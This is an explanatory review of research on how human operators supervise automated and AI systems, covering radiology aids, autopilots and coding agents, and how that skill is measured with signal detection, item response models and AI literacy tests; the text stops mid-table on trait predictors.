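# Operator Expertise with Automated and AI Systems: How It Varies and How Training Transfers

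## What operators of automated systems do, and what skill at it consists of

Automation is technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Examples include an airliner's autopilot and software that grades medical images or writes computer code. Nearly all automation still has an operator, someone who uses the system, watches over it or can override it. Operators differ in how well they do this, and the same operator may do it well with one system and badly with another. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied this for more than forty years, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Newer research covers AI assistants.

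Skill with automation is the ability to set up, monitor, judge and correct an automated system so that the operator and system together get good results. Task knowledge is competence in the work itself, such as reading mammograms, flying or programming. The two overlap, and how much they overlap is one of the harder questions in the field.

### One wrong suggestion, followed through

A radiologist reads fifty mammograms with an aid, an automated system whose advice she may accept or reject. For each image, the aid suggests a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions are correct. Later, she opens an image where the suggested category does not match what she sees.

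*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade images with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and twelve of the last forty suggestions were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded far fewer images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

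In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divides the supervision of a machine into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. His list suits factories and aircraft best, but the radiologist's job has the same parts.

The radiologist's work with a real product would begin with setup, before the first image. *AI for Radiology* (Tejani, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), a primer for practising radiologists, covers the intended use of an aid, how software generates and displays its results, and why a result may be missing when the radiologist sits down to read. A radiologist who mistakes a missing result for a normal one has misunderstood the system, however well she understands the breast. She needs a mental model, which is a working picture of what goes into the system, what happens to it there and what comes out. The radiologists in the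 experiment had almost nothing to build one from except ten correct suggestions, which the experimenters had included to establish the aid's credibility.

The next task, monitoring, requires attention. Staying attentive is fairly easy for the radiologist, who has a new result to look at with every image, but an operator in a chemical plant may watch steady dials all night. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process control that researchers still build on, cites laboratory studies of vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also need to know what the process should be doing at that moment. An automatic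 controller can make monitoring harder by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until nobody can control it.

Then the radiologist has to judge the output. She needs task knowledge to form her own view of the image, and she needs to know when the aid tends to fail so that she can decide whether to rely on its output or her own view. Knowing that the aid does badly on, say, dense tissue would help her much more with a particular image than knowing only that it is "usually right".

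Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists using AI aids in three departments of one large American hospital. The aids' results often differed from the radiologists' own judgments and came without explanations. Radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly compared the aid's result with their own findings and reconciled the two, which took considerable time when they were already overstretched. Those working on breast cancer and bone age mostly ignored the aid or accepted its result without much reflection.

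Good and bad judgment can look the same to an observer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents who changed their grading after seeing an AI result sometimes said they had noticed something they had missed, and sometimes said they simply trusted the AI more than themselves. Operators can also judge correctly but act wrongly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents who had graded an image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in about a fifth of cases.

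Operators' ability to judge automation is also limited. Employers often install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Bainbridge thought this was strictly impossible, because a person cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules when it works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator can only decide whether the result looks acceptable.

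A radiologist can step in with a few keystrokes. For a pilot or plant operator, stepping in is often the hardest part of the job because it takes manual skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge worried that such skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Something is probably wrong with the plant at that point, so the operator needs to be better than average.

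Besides knowing how the plant works in general, the operator needs to know its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm does not have that time.

Recovery means bringing the work back to a safe or correct state and finding out what went wrong. Where a shutdown has few consequences, the operator can shut down first and diagnose the fault afterwards, but a flight crew has to keep the aircraft flying while they work out the fault. Recovery is easier to overlook in radiology. A radiologist who catches one bad suggestion should reconsider similar images on which she agreed with the aid earlier, and revise her understanding of where it fails. This is Sheridan's "learning from experience", and it shapes how she sets up and monitors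 the system next time.

### The vocabulary of good and bad reliance

Much of the research depends on a few terms that everyday speech treats as interchangeable. Lee and See's widely used review, *Trust in automation*, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. One can occur without the other. An operator may trust a system completely and still not use it because engaging it takes longer than doing the job by hand.

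Calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it really is. The term also applies to people's opinions of their own judgement. If a radiologist sees an aid make ten correct suggestions and expects it to be right every time, but it is right on only 28 of the next 40, she is badly calibrated. Lee and See call her error overtrust and the opposite error distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability, and specificity, which is whether that trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. Someone could be right about an aid's average accuracy and still not know which of its outputs to doubt.

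Appropriate reliance is accepting an aid's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The radiologist's reliance would be perfectly appropriate if she accepted the 28 good suggestions and rejected the 12 bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires both telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. A count of how often somebody agrees with an aid measures neither, so researchers have devised more elaborate formulas.

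Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Lee and See recount what looks like a case of it on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Automation bias is giving an aid's output more weight than the other available evidence justifies. A doctor shows it if she trusts a computer alert over normal blood tests and a visibly well patient. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the aid left unmarked. In a commission error, the operator follows the aid's wrong advice, as when a radiologist sends a healthy woman for a biopsy because the aid suggested a high-suspicion category.

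Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, treats them as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with the automated one. Both affect experts as well as beginners. The review concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency, but this leaves open whether more complex practice would.

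Transfer is the effect of learning in one situation on performance in another. Near transfer occurs between similar situations, as when a pilot moves to a sister model of her old airliner and can work its autopilot almost at once. Far transfer occurs between situations that differ more, as when a radiologist's habit of forming her own opinion before looking at an image aid also makes her better at checking AI-written reports. Transfer is negative when earlier learning makes performance worse. For example, a driver used to a car that brakes by itself for stopped traffic may wait too long to brake in a car that does not.

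### Autopilots and AI assistants

An autopilot has modes, which are settings with their own rules, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed route. The pilot has to know which mode is active, what the aircraft will do next in that mode, and when the system will change modes without a command. This is a lot to learn, and pilots do make mistakes. But the manufacturer can document the modes and their rules, which normally stay the same from month to month, so instructors can teach them and have pilots practice known failures in a simulator. Bainbridge warned that even for such systems, no list of failures is complete. Instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

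*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the overseer's job has grown. With older AI systems, a person checked a single output, such as a risk score. A language model produces long text or code, often with no single right answer to check it against, and it may have unreliable abilities that its makers neither programmed nor anticipated. An AI agent also carries out many steps by itself, choosing tools and acting on files or accounts faster than a person can meaningfully review. The overseer is usually just the user, who has to supervise the agent while trying to get a piece of work done.

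The operator's job still has the same steps after this change, but the effort is distributed differently among them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced, who regularly used coding agents. Setting up the agent had become a skill in itself. Some developers maintained a file of instructions for the agent or a list of things it must never delete, and many drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces before letting it start. Others kept the default settings.

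Few of the developers watched the agent while it ran. Most put their effort into reviewing the finished code, which they found slow because they had not written it. Their interventions were crude compared with a pilot's. One developer found that redirecting an agent that had gone off track did not work, and instead stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. After each correction, developers had to review the whole output again because the agent might have changed something elsewhere.

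These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the interviewers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. The interviewers suspect that monitoring was rare partly because the tasks were small. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that longer tasks will not bring monitoring back. Approving every action of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour would defeat the purpose of having one, while looking only at overall patterns would catch harm too late. They argue that operators must therefore exert their influence mostly beforehand, by setting rules, limits and conditions for calling a human, and afterwards, through inspection and revision. They compare this to a manager delegating work, except that a manager can rely on years of shared professional background, which an agent's user has to spell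 out.

The company that runs an assistant may also replace the model without changing the assistant's name or interface. What a user has learned from experience about its mistakes may then be out of date, with nothing on the screen to show this. Some users do not know which model they are using. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used an agent that another team had set up, and believed that team had probably picked the model.

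The difference is one of degree, and the radiologist's aid falls somewhere in the middle. It does one job, like an autopilot, but she cannot look up its rules. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says more generally that people who monitor AI often have to interpret probabilistic and shifting signals, whereas older automation gave them deterministic ones. It tentatively concludes that overseers may need new forms of expertise.

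### How separate the skill is, and how specific

Whether they do depends on how separate skill with automation is from skill at the task, and on how closely it is tied to one system. Most of the research on operators bears on one of these two questions.

There are reasons both to treat skill with automation as part of domain expertise and to treat it as separate. Mitchell and colleagues regard solid domain knowledge as a prerequisite for taking over when automation fails, and someone who cannot read a mammogram is unlikely to catch a wrong reading of one. Yet *Automation Policy* (2013), from the European aviation regulator EASA, describes pilots who may have one skill without the other. Senior pilots may be less comfortable with automation, while newer pilots may lack the basic flying skills they need when it disconnects. The hospital study also suggests a separate skill, though less directly.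 All three departments had trained radiologists, but only one regularly used what its aid offered. That difference could equally reflect the different aids or the time each department had to spare.

For training, the most important question is whether operators' skill is specific to one system or carries over to others. Knowledge of an autopilot's modes is specific to that autopilot, and so is knowing which images a particular aid gets wrong. Habits such as forming one's own view before looking at the aid's, or checking hardest where an error would do the most harm, should be useful with almost any system. An employer whose staff rely mainly on system-specific knowledge will have to retrain them whenever the software changes. If they rely mainly on general habits, a good course could remain useful through several generations of software, provided that people do carry such habits from one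 system to the next.

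## How skill with automated systems is measured

To test whether habits carry over, researchers need a score for the operator alone that they can compare before and after training or across systems. Employers usually have only a joint score, such as the share of scans that a radiologist and an automated aid graded correctly together, or the number of tasks a programmer finished with a coding agent. A joint score combines the effects of the operator's task knowledge, the quality of the aid and the operator's skill at using it.

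### What a joint score leaves out

If an aid is right 90% of the time, an operator who accepts every output without reading it makes the correct decision 90% of the time. An operator who checks every output, but rejects as many right ones as wrong ones, has the same accuracy. If their employer switches to an aid that is right 97% of the time, the first operator's accuracy rises to 97%, even though that operator has learned nothing.

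The joint score of a person and an automated aid does not measure how well the aid performs by itself. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people recruited online answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama. When people used the chatbots, the gap was 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who first tried the question themselves.

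Users narrowed the accuracy gap between GPT-4o and Llama by lowering GPT-4o's accuracy and raising Llama's. They often asked GPT-4o a vaguer question than the one on their screen, leaving out a number or a condition. Chang and colleagues examined cases where GPT-4o always solved the question by itself but the user ended up with a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of these cases. Users also recognised some of the models' mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

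Researchers compare a human-AI pair's score with the scores of the person alone and the AI alone. The pair shows augmentation if it beats the person, and synergy if it beats both. A person who scores 60% alone and 80% with an aid that scores 85% by itself shows augmentation but no synergy. PYMNTS's *AI and Humans* reports on a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments, in which human-AI pairs did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines whether this result partly reflects how researchers set up the experiments. Seeing the correct answer after each case helps people learn which sources to rely on, and participants who never get that feedback are still beginners with the aid when the experiment ends.

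Both baselines help an employer decide whether to buy an aid, but they don't measure how good a particular operator is. The pair's score can rise because the operator knows more about the work, uses the aid better or has a better aid.

### Separating wrong outputs from right ones

A more direct approach is to give operators a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and record which ones they reject. Researchers can then score the results with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar. It needs two proportions. H is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and F is the share of right outputs that the operator rejects. The first measure computed from them is

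d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure d' (pronounced "d-prime") is zero for someone who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, and it grows as the person tells them apart better. The other measure is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

This describes the operator's general leaning. A positive c means a tendency to accept, and a negative c means a tendency to reject.

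Suppose two operators each review 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 16 | 16 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 180) | 9 | 72 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| d' | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| c | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 187 | 124 |

For operator A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d' of about 2.49. Operator B has the same H, but z(0.40) is −0.25, so d' is only about 1.10. The two would get the same score on a test that counted only the failures they caught. But B sends back 72 good outputs that somebody then has to check or redo, and only 16 of B's 88 rejections are real errors.

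Counting correct decisions does separate A from B, but it also gives a high score to an operator who accepts everything. That operator would make 180 correct decisions, far more than B and only seven fewer than A, while catching no errors.

B's low d' is a worse sign than B's negative c. A leaning towards rejection may be sensible where a missed error could kill a patient, and an instructor can shift it just by explaining the consequences of each kind of mistake. Becoming less suspicious would not help B much. With a d' of 1.10, B would catch about 6 of the 20 wrong outputs if B rejected only 9 right ones, as A does.

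These formulas assume that how wrong an output looks to the operator follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. They also give no finite value for someone who catches every failure, because z(1) is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count. A single accept-or-reject decision suits a BI-RADS category better than 500 lines of code with two wrong lines. For code, an experimenter has to plant known errors and score each part separately.

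More importantly, d' still reflects task knowledge. Operator A may score higher than B just from reading mammograms better, with no special skill with aids. To separate the two skills, the experimenter also has to test both operators without the aid, ideally on similar cases.

### Why one or two failures cannot rank people

Good automation rarely fails, so a realistic experimental session may include only one or two failures. That is too few to tell which of two operators is better. If one operator would catch 80% of failures in the long run and another 60%, and each meets a single failure, there is a 32% chance that only the better operator catches it, a 12% chance that only the worse one does, and a 56% chance that they tie. With two failures each, the test ranks them correctly 46% of the time and in the wrong order 15% of the time. With twenty each, it ranks them correctly about nine times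 in ten.

A test with 20 wrong outputs still leaves a lot of doubt about one person's skill. Operator A caught 16 of the 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Adding more correct outputs to the test would barely help, because about four-fifths of the uncertainty in A's d' comes from the 20 wrong ones.

A single failure per person can still be enough to compare groups. If fifty pilots who took a course and fifty who did not each face one failure, the difference between the groups' detection rates is informative, although no individual pilot's result is. Many training experiments make this kind of comparison, which can show that a course works on average but not which trainees have become good at the job.

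Test results also depend on the kind of failure, because an operator who misses a frozen sensor might immediately notice a reading in the wrong units. A test with one failure therefore partly measures whether the operator happens to be good at noticing that kind. Responses to surprise are hard to test more than once per participant, because after the first failure the participant is probably looking for the next.

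Experimenters can include more failures, but this makes the test less realistic. The aid in the mammogram experiment failed so often that a hospital would soon have stopped using it. People who see errors that often may also become more watchful than they would be with a product that fails once a month, so a high score in such a test is weak evidence of vigilance on the job.

### Recording how people check

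Because a session includes few failures, researchers can instead measure how much operators check the automation's output, whether that output is right or wrong. In a simulated control room, the experimenter can hide each reading behind a button so that the computer records which ones the operator opens. If an aid diagnoses a leaking valve and confirming the diagnosis takes four readings, an operator who opens two before accepting it has sampled half of the necessary information. Bahner and colleagues scored operators this way in their work on training. This method yields a score for every diagnosis in a session, not just for the one or two failures.

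Scoring how well operators sample readings requires someone to decide which readings are necessary. An operator who skips a reading on a very reliable aid, where an error would do little harm, is not necessarily complacent and may be using time well. An operator who opens every reading in the plant gets a perfect sampling score but may not know what to look for.

When the information is always in view, researchers use eye tracking. It can show how long a radiologist looked at the breast tissue and how long at the aid's marks, and whether she searched the image before or after seeing the marks. It doesn't show what she took in, since people can look at something without noticing it, just as Bainbridge's operators could write down numbers without noticing them. The closest equivalents for an AI assistant are records of whether the user opened a cited source or ran the tests on a piece of code.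 These records also don't show whether the user understood the result.

Detection time is the delay between the start of a fault and the operator's response to it. It matters greatly in a cockpit, where a late response can change the outcome. An operator who never notices the fault has no detection time, so leaving such cases out of the average makes operators who miss faults look faster than they are. Researchers usually record a missed fault as "longer than the session" and use statistics that can handle such entries. They also need to count false alarms, because an operator who intervenes at every small fluctuation will respond quickly to real faults too. Detection time is less informative for coding agents, since most developers judge the finished code instead of watching the agent. A better measure there would be how much further work the agent built on a mistake before anyone noticed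 it.

Response time is harder to interpret, because an expert who sees that a suggestion is right may accept it within seconds, and a careless user may accept it just as fast. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people solving logic puzzles, deals with part of this problem by treating accuracy and response time as two noisy measures of one underlying ability. Its statistical model estimates each person's ability before and after a phase with AI help, and relates the change to how much of the solving the person did independently in that phase. This measures the change in people's ability at puzzles, so their skill at using the AI would need a separate estimate.

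### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is easy to measure in principle. The experimenter asks people how often they expect an aid to be right and compares their answers with how often it is right. People's confidence in their own decisions can be checked the same way. An operator who says she is 90% sure on average, but is right in 35 of 50 cases (70%), is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

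Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers each answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person, and the size of their bonus depended on how accurate the second estimate was. The experimenters chose AI models that matched the human counterparts' accuracy on each topic. Participants who received no feedback still expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and the other person to beat them by only 0.8.

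Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less across types of problem than a person's. In Lee and See's terms, this is a weakness of resolution and specificity. An average can hide it, so a useful calibration test collects separate estimates for each topic or type of case. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) draws a similar distinction for decision aids by measuring both users' sensitivity and their calibration. Operators are sensitive if their estimates rise and fall with the aid's real reliability, even if every estimate is ten points too high.

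People's confidence can become less accurate even when they use an aid as well as before. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments with six questions about visual details in films, chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, those working alone declined 36% of questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. Across the experiments, people alone answered 27.5% of questions correctly, while people with access to the AI answered 9.2% correctly and were much more confident. An "I don't know" option is easy to add to almost any test, and it shows when people would choose not to answer, which a forced choice conceals. But because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments measure H but not F, so a participant who distrusted everything the AI produced would have looked like an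 expert.

When people use an aid too little, the training they need depends on the reason. A researcher at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy separates under-use into overconfidence in one's own information and "AI neglect", which means treating the AI as less accurate than it is. Both make people move too little towards the AI's answer. In a fact-checking experiment, overconfidence explained most of the shortfall, so teaching those participants how good the AI was would have addressed the smaller problem.

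Users need to know more than an aid's reliability to decide how much weight to give its agreement. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) describes a model of joint decisions that includes a further bias, counting the same evidence twice. If the AI reached its answer from the same information as the user, its agreement adds little, but users may take it as independent confirmation. In a test with physics, mathematics and moral questions, adjusting people's trust in the AI raised joint accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. This modest gain suggests that perfect calibration would not turn a weak user of AI into a strong one, at least on questions of this sort.

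### Separate scores for ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to extract a score for skill with AI from the joint results themselves. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that allows for the difficulty of each question when estimating a person's ability. In the standard two-parameter form, which *AUDITA* (2026) uses to compare people with AI at answering questions about audio recordings, the chance of a correct answer is

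P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

Riedl and Weidmann give each person a second ability, κ, for work with an AI. With a set to 1 and everything else left out, the idea comes down to two equations:

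Alone: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

With AI: P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(κ − b)))

Their own model is Bayesian and also accounts for differences between the AI models and changes in how a user behaves from one question to the next.

κ is a better measure than the gain in a person's score because people who do well alone have less room to improve. On a question of difficulty 0, Ana, with a θ of 1 and a κ of 1.5, has a 73% chance of answering correctly alone and an 82% chance with AI. Ben, with a θ of −1 and a κ of 1, has a 27% chance alone and a 73% chance with AI. Ben gains 46 points and Ana gains 9, but Ana is the better user of AI as measured by κ.

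Riedl and Weidmann applied the model to data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI help. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People with high solo ability performed best with AI, while people with lower solo ability gained the most, as in the example. A before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the second pattern, because some people who do badly alone are unlucky and would improve on the next questions anyway. Estimating ability from everyone's answers together reduces this problem.

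The case for treating θ and κ as separate abilities is that doing so improves prediction. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that separating them improved the expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts answers not used to fit it, by 50.9 (standard error 10.2). This improvement of about five standard errors is strong evidence that one ability score per person is not enough.

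Solo ability and ability with AI can be distinct and still correlated, as height and weight are. Popular accounts have gone further than the results. Envisioning's *Human-AI Synergy* states that solo ability did not reliably predict ability with AI, and a company that sells a tool for measuring collaboration published a post called *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025). Riedl and Weidmann's finding that able people performed best with AI does not support that title.

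Riedl and Weidmann found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows, believes or wants, predicted how well people performed with AI but not how well they performed alone. A user with this ability might realise that the AI cannot see the diagram in front of her, and describe it. Riedl and Rosas found that access to AI gave no detectable benefit at a theory-of-mind score of zero. The interval around that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a real benefit remains possible.

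According to the company's post, the theory-of-mind scores came from users' messages to the AI. Users scored well if they explained what they already knew or asked whether the AI might be wrong, and badly if they typed a few keywords. If so, it is less surprising that the scores predicted how well users did with AI but not how well they did alone, since the scores describe behaviour in the same conversations whose results they predict. A separate theory-of-mind test taken beforehand would be more convincing. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the AI gave the same user better responses on questions where the user did more perspective-taking. This is harder to explain away because stable traits such as intelligence or education cannot account for differences within one person, although some questions may be easier to explain to a machine.

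### Would the second ability hold elsewhere?

If κ is a general ability, an employer could measure it once and expect the result to hold after the next software update. Some evidence suggests that it is general. Riedl and Rosas report that users who gained more on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to gain more on questions it could not, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). Merely copying the AI's answers would not produce that pattern. They also found no sign that particular users did better or worse with AI depending on how hard the question was.

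The two sets of questions differ less than they seem to, because the AI sometimes did solve the "questions the AI could not solve." Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which the user reached the right answer to a question that the AI nearly always got wrong by itself. In almost half of them, the AI had given the user the right answer. Those users may have asked in a way that helped, which would be a skill.

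The design of the data sets a firmer limit. Riedl and Weidmann used existing benchmark data, apparently from ChatBench, which covers the same two models and three subjects. Each ChatBench participant saw only one subject and one model, and answered 3 questions alone and 9 with AI in a single sitting. Half also attempted the 9 alone first. The data can therefore show that people differ in how well they do with AI, but not whether someone who did well with GPT-4o on algebra would also do well with Llama, or on an ethical dilemma. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge part of this limit, noting that with a single AI partner, nobody can separate out how well a particular person and a particular AI suit each other.

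Nine questions are also too few to judge one person reliably. If someone's true success rate is 70%, their score on nine questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The model pools data across participants and can describe the whole group well, but a manager should not use nine answers to decide who gets to supervise an agent.

ChatBench used school and college questions that GPT-4o often got wrong, which were screened for mistakes with the help of o1, a stronger OpenAI model. The best models of late 2026 answer nearly all such questions correctly, so a user could get a top score by pasting in the question and copying the answer. With these models, κ would mostly measure willingness to accept the model's answers. Measuring skill with a current model requires harder tasks, probably ones that last hours and produce something longer than a multiple-choice answer.

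In a small forecasting pilot reported in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (Ming, 2026), perspective-taking was one of the traits that distinguished the people who reasoned best with AI, and raw cognitive ability was not. This hint from a different task fits Riedl and Weidmann's result, but the pilot involved different people. The decisive experiment would give the same people several models and several kinds of work, estimate κ separately for each combination, and measure how strongly the estimates correlate. A correlation near 0.8 would justify speaking of a general skill, while one near 0.2 would mean that most of what κ captures is specific to one system or one kind of task.

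### AI literacy questionnaires and tests

Many organisations assess AI literacy rather than performance. AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to use them. Most questionnaires rely on self-report, in which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can tell when an AI's answer is unreliable". Objective tests use questions with right answers, for example which of four requests a chatbot without internet access is most likely to answer with made-up information.

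Self-report questionnaires are easy to administer, and their questions do not go out of date when the software changes. But someone who cannot recognise an unreliable answer is unlikely to know this, and will probably agree with a statement such as "I can tell when an answer is unreliable." Self-ratings also reflect general confidence. If confident people both rate their skills highly and report getting a lot out of AI, the two ratings will correlate even if neither is related to results.

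Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, built a 20-question multiple-choice test of generative AI literacy. Students' scores on the test predicted their performance on chatbot tasks better than their ratings of their own proficiency did. Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who rated their AI literacy higher judged their performance less accurately.

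Self-ratings can still help identify what people feel unsure about, and so which course to offer, but they are a poor way to judge whether the course worked. People who have just spent a day studying AI will feel more competent regardless of what they learned, and a good lesson on how AI fails might lower their ratings while improving their judgement.

Objective tests also have limits, because they measure knowledge rather than behavior. A radiologist may answer every question about automation bias correctly and still follow a diagnostic aid's wrong suggestion at the end of a long shift. Questions about what AI cannot do also become outdated quickly, so an up-to-date respondent may lose marks for a correct answer.

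### Grading skill from transcripts

AI assistants record what users type, which older automation rarely did. There are too many conversations for people to read, so researchers use another language model to grade them for signs of skill, such as whether the user gave enough context or questioned the answer. Anthropic's studies of how people use its assistant Claude rely largely on this method. It covers real work on a larger scale than laboratory studies can, and it does not require users to take a test.

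The grading is most trustworthy when the labels are close to factual. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full conversation, the correct answer and the user's final choice. They asked it whether the user had copied the question nearly word for word and whether the AI's first and last answers were right. A person could check these labels quickly. A label like "the user evaluated the output critically" requires much more interpretation and usually has no answer key.

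Without a key, the grader cannot compute H and F. It can count how often users challenge the AI, but a user who asks "are you sure?" after every answer resembles operator B. A grading model may also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. If both get the same fact wrong, the grader will mark a user who accepts the error as sensible and one who objects as confused.

Transcripts also miss much of an operator's skill. Developers can do much of their reviewing in an editor that the chat does not record, so the transcript of a developer who ran the tests and read every line before accepting a piece of code can be identical to that of one who accepted it unchecked. Tasks that a user wisely chose not to give the AI leave no transcript at all. A grader that sees only the conversation will tend to reward people who reason in the chat, and will underrate those who check answers with a colleague,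 a calculator or the patient.

Comparing the model's grades with human readers' grades shows whether the two agree, but the human readers see the same incomplete record. A stronger check uses outcomes from outside the conversation. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) derives behavioural traits from students' chats and from coding sessions, and tests whether the traits predict results for people whose data was not used to derive them. The traits must predict these results better than each person's average on earlier tasks does. For the coding sessions, the method also adjusts for task difficulty, since fixing a web page is easier than building a distributed system. For the students, the outcome is exam scores, which mainly reflect what they learned about the subject, so a student could use the AI skilfully to finish every assignment and still do badly in the exam.

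## Abilities and personality traits that predict performance with automation

An air force has to choose its drone operators before they have worked with the system, so it can only select them on qualities it can measure beforehand, such as memory, attention and personality. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) reviewed for the US Air Force how well such qualities predict performance with automation, and pooled the correlations from existing experiments in a meta-analysis.

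In Brady and colleagues' model, a trait influences the operator's state, such as stress, boredom, trust or awareness of the situation. That state influences behaviour, such as how often the operator checks a display, and the behaviour influences results, such as how many faults go unnoticed. The working environment can strengthen or weaken each link. For example, an anxious operator may do badly when juggling several tasks, because stress takes up memory that the tasks need, but do well with fewer tasks at once. They wanted to know why a trait predicts performance because a correlation found with today's system may not hold for the next one. They could test only parts of the model, since too few comparable studies covered workload, complacency or awareness of the situation.

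### What the pooled experiments show

Spatial ability, the skill of picturing objects and turning them in the mind, was the strongest predictor of performance with automation, with a correlation of 0.52. Working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it, was the second strongest, at 0.43.

Correlations are hard to picture. It is easier to ask how often, if we pick two people at random, the one with the higher test score also performs better. If test scores and performance together follow a bell-curve distribution, the answer is

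P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. The formula works because the gap between two people's test scores and the gap between their performances also have a correlation of r, and P is the chance that both gaps point the same way. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, which is a coin toss. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 60%, and spatial ability's 0.52 gives 67%.

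Brady and colleagues also pooled studies of monitoring and of multitasking, including studies without automation, because operators of automated systems do a lot of both.

| Trait | Correlation with performance using automation | Chance that the higher scorer does better | Correlation with monitoring | Correlation with multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 64% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
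| Attentional control (self-rated) | 0.33 | 61% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 58% | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | 45% | −0.15 | −0.16 |

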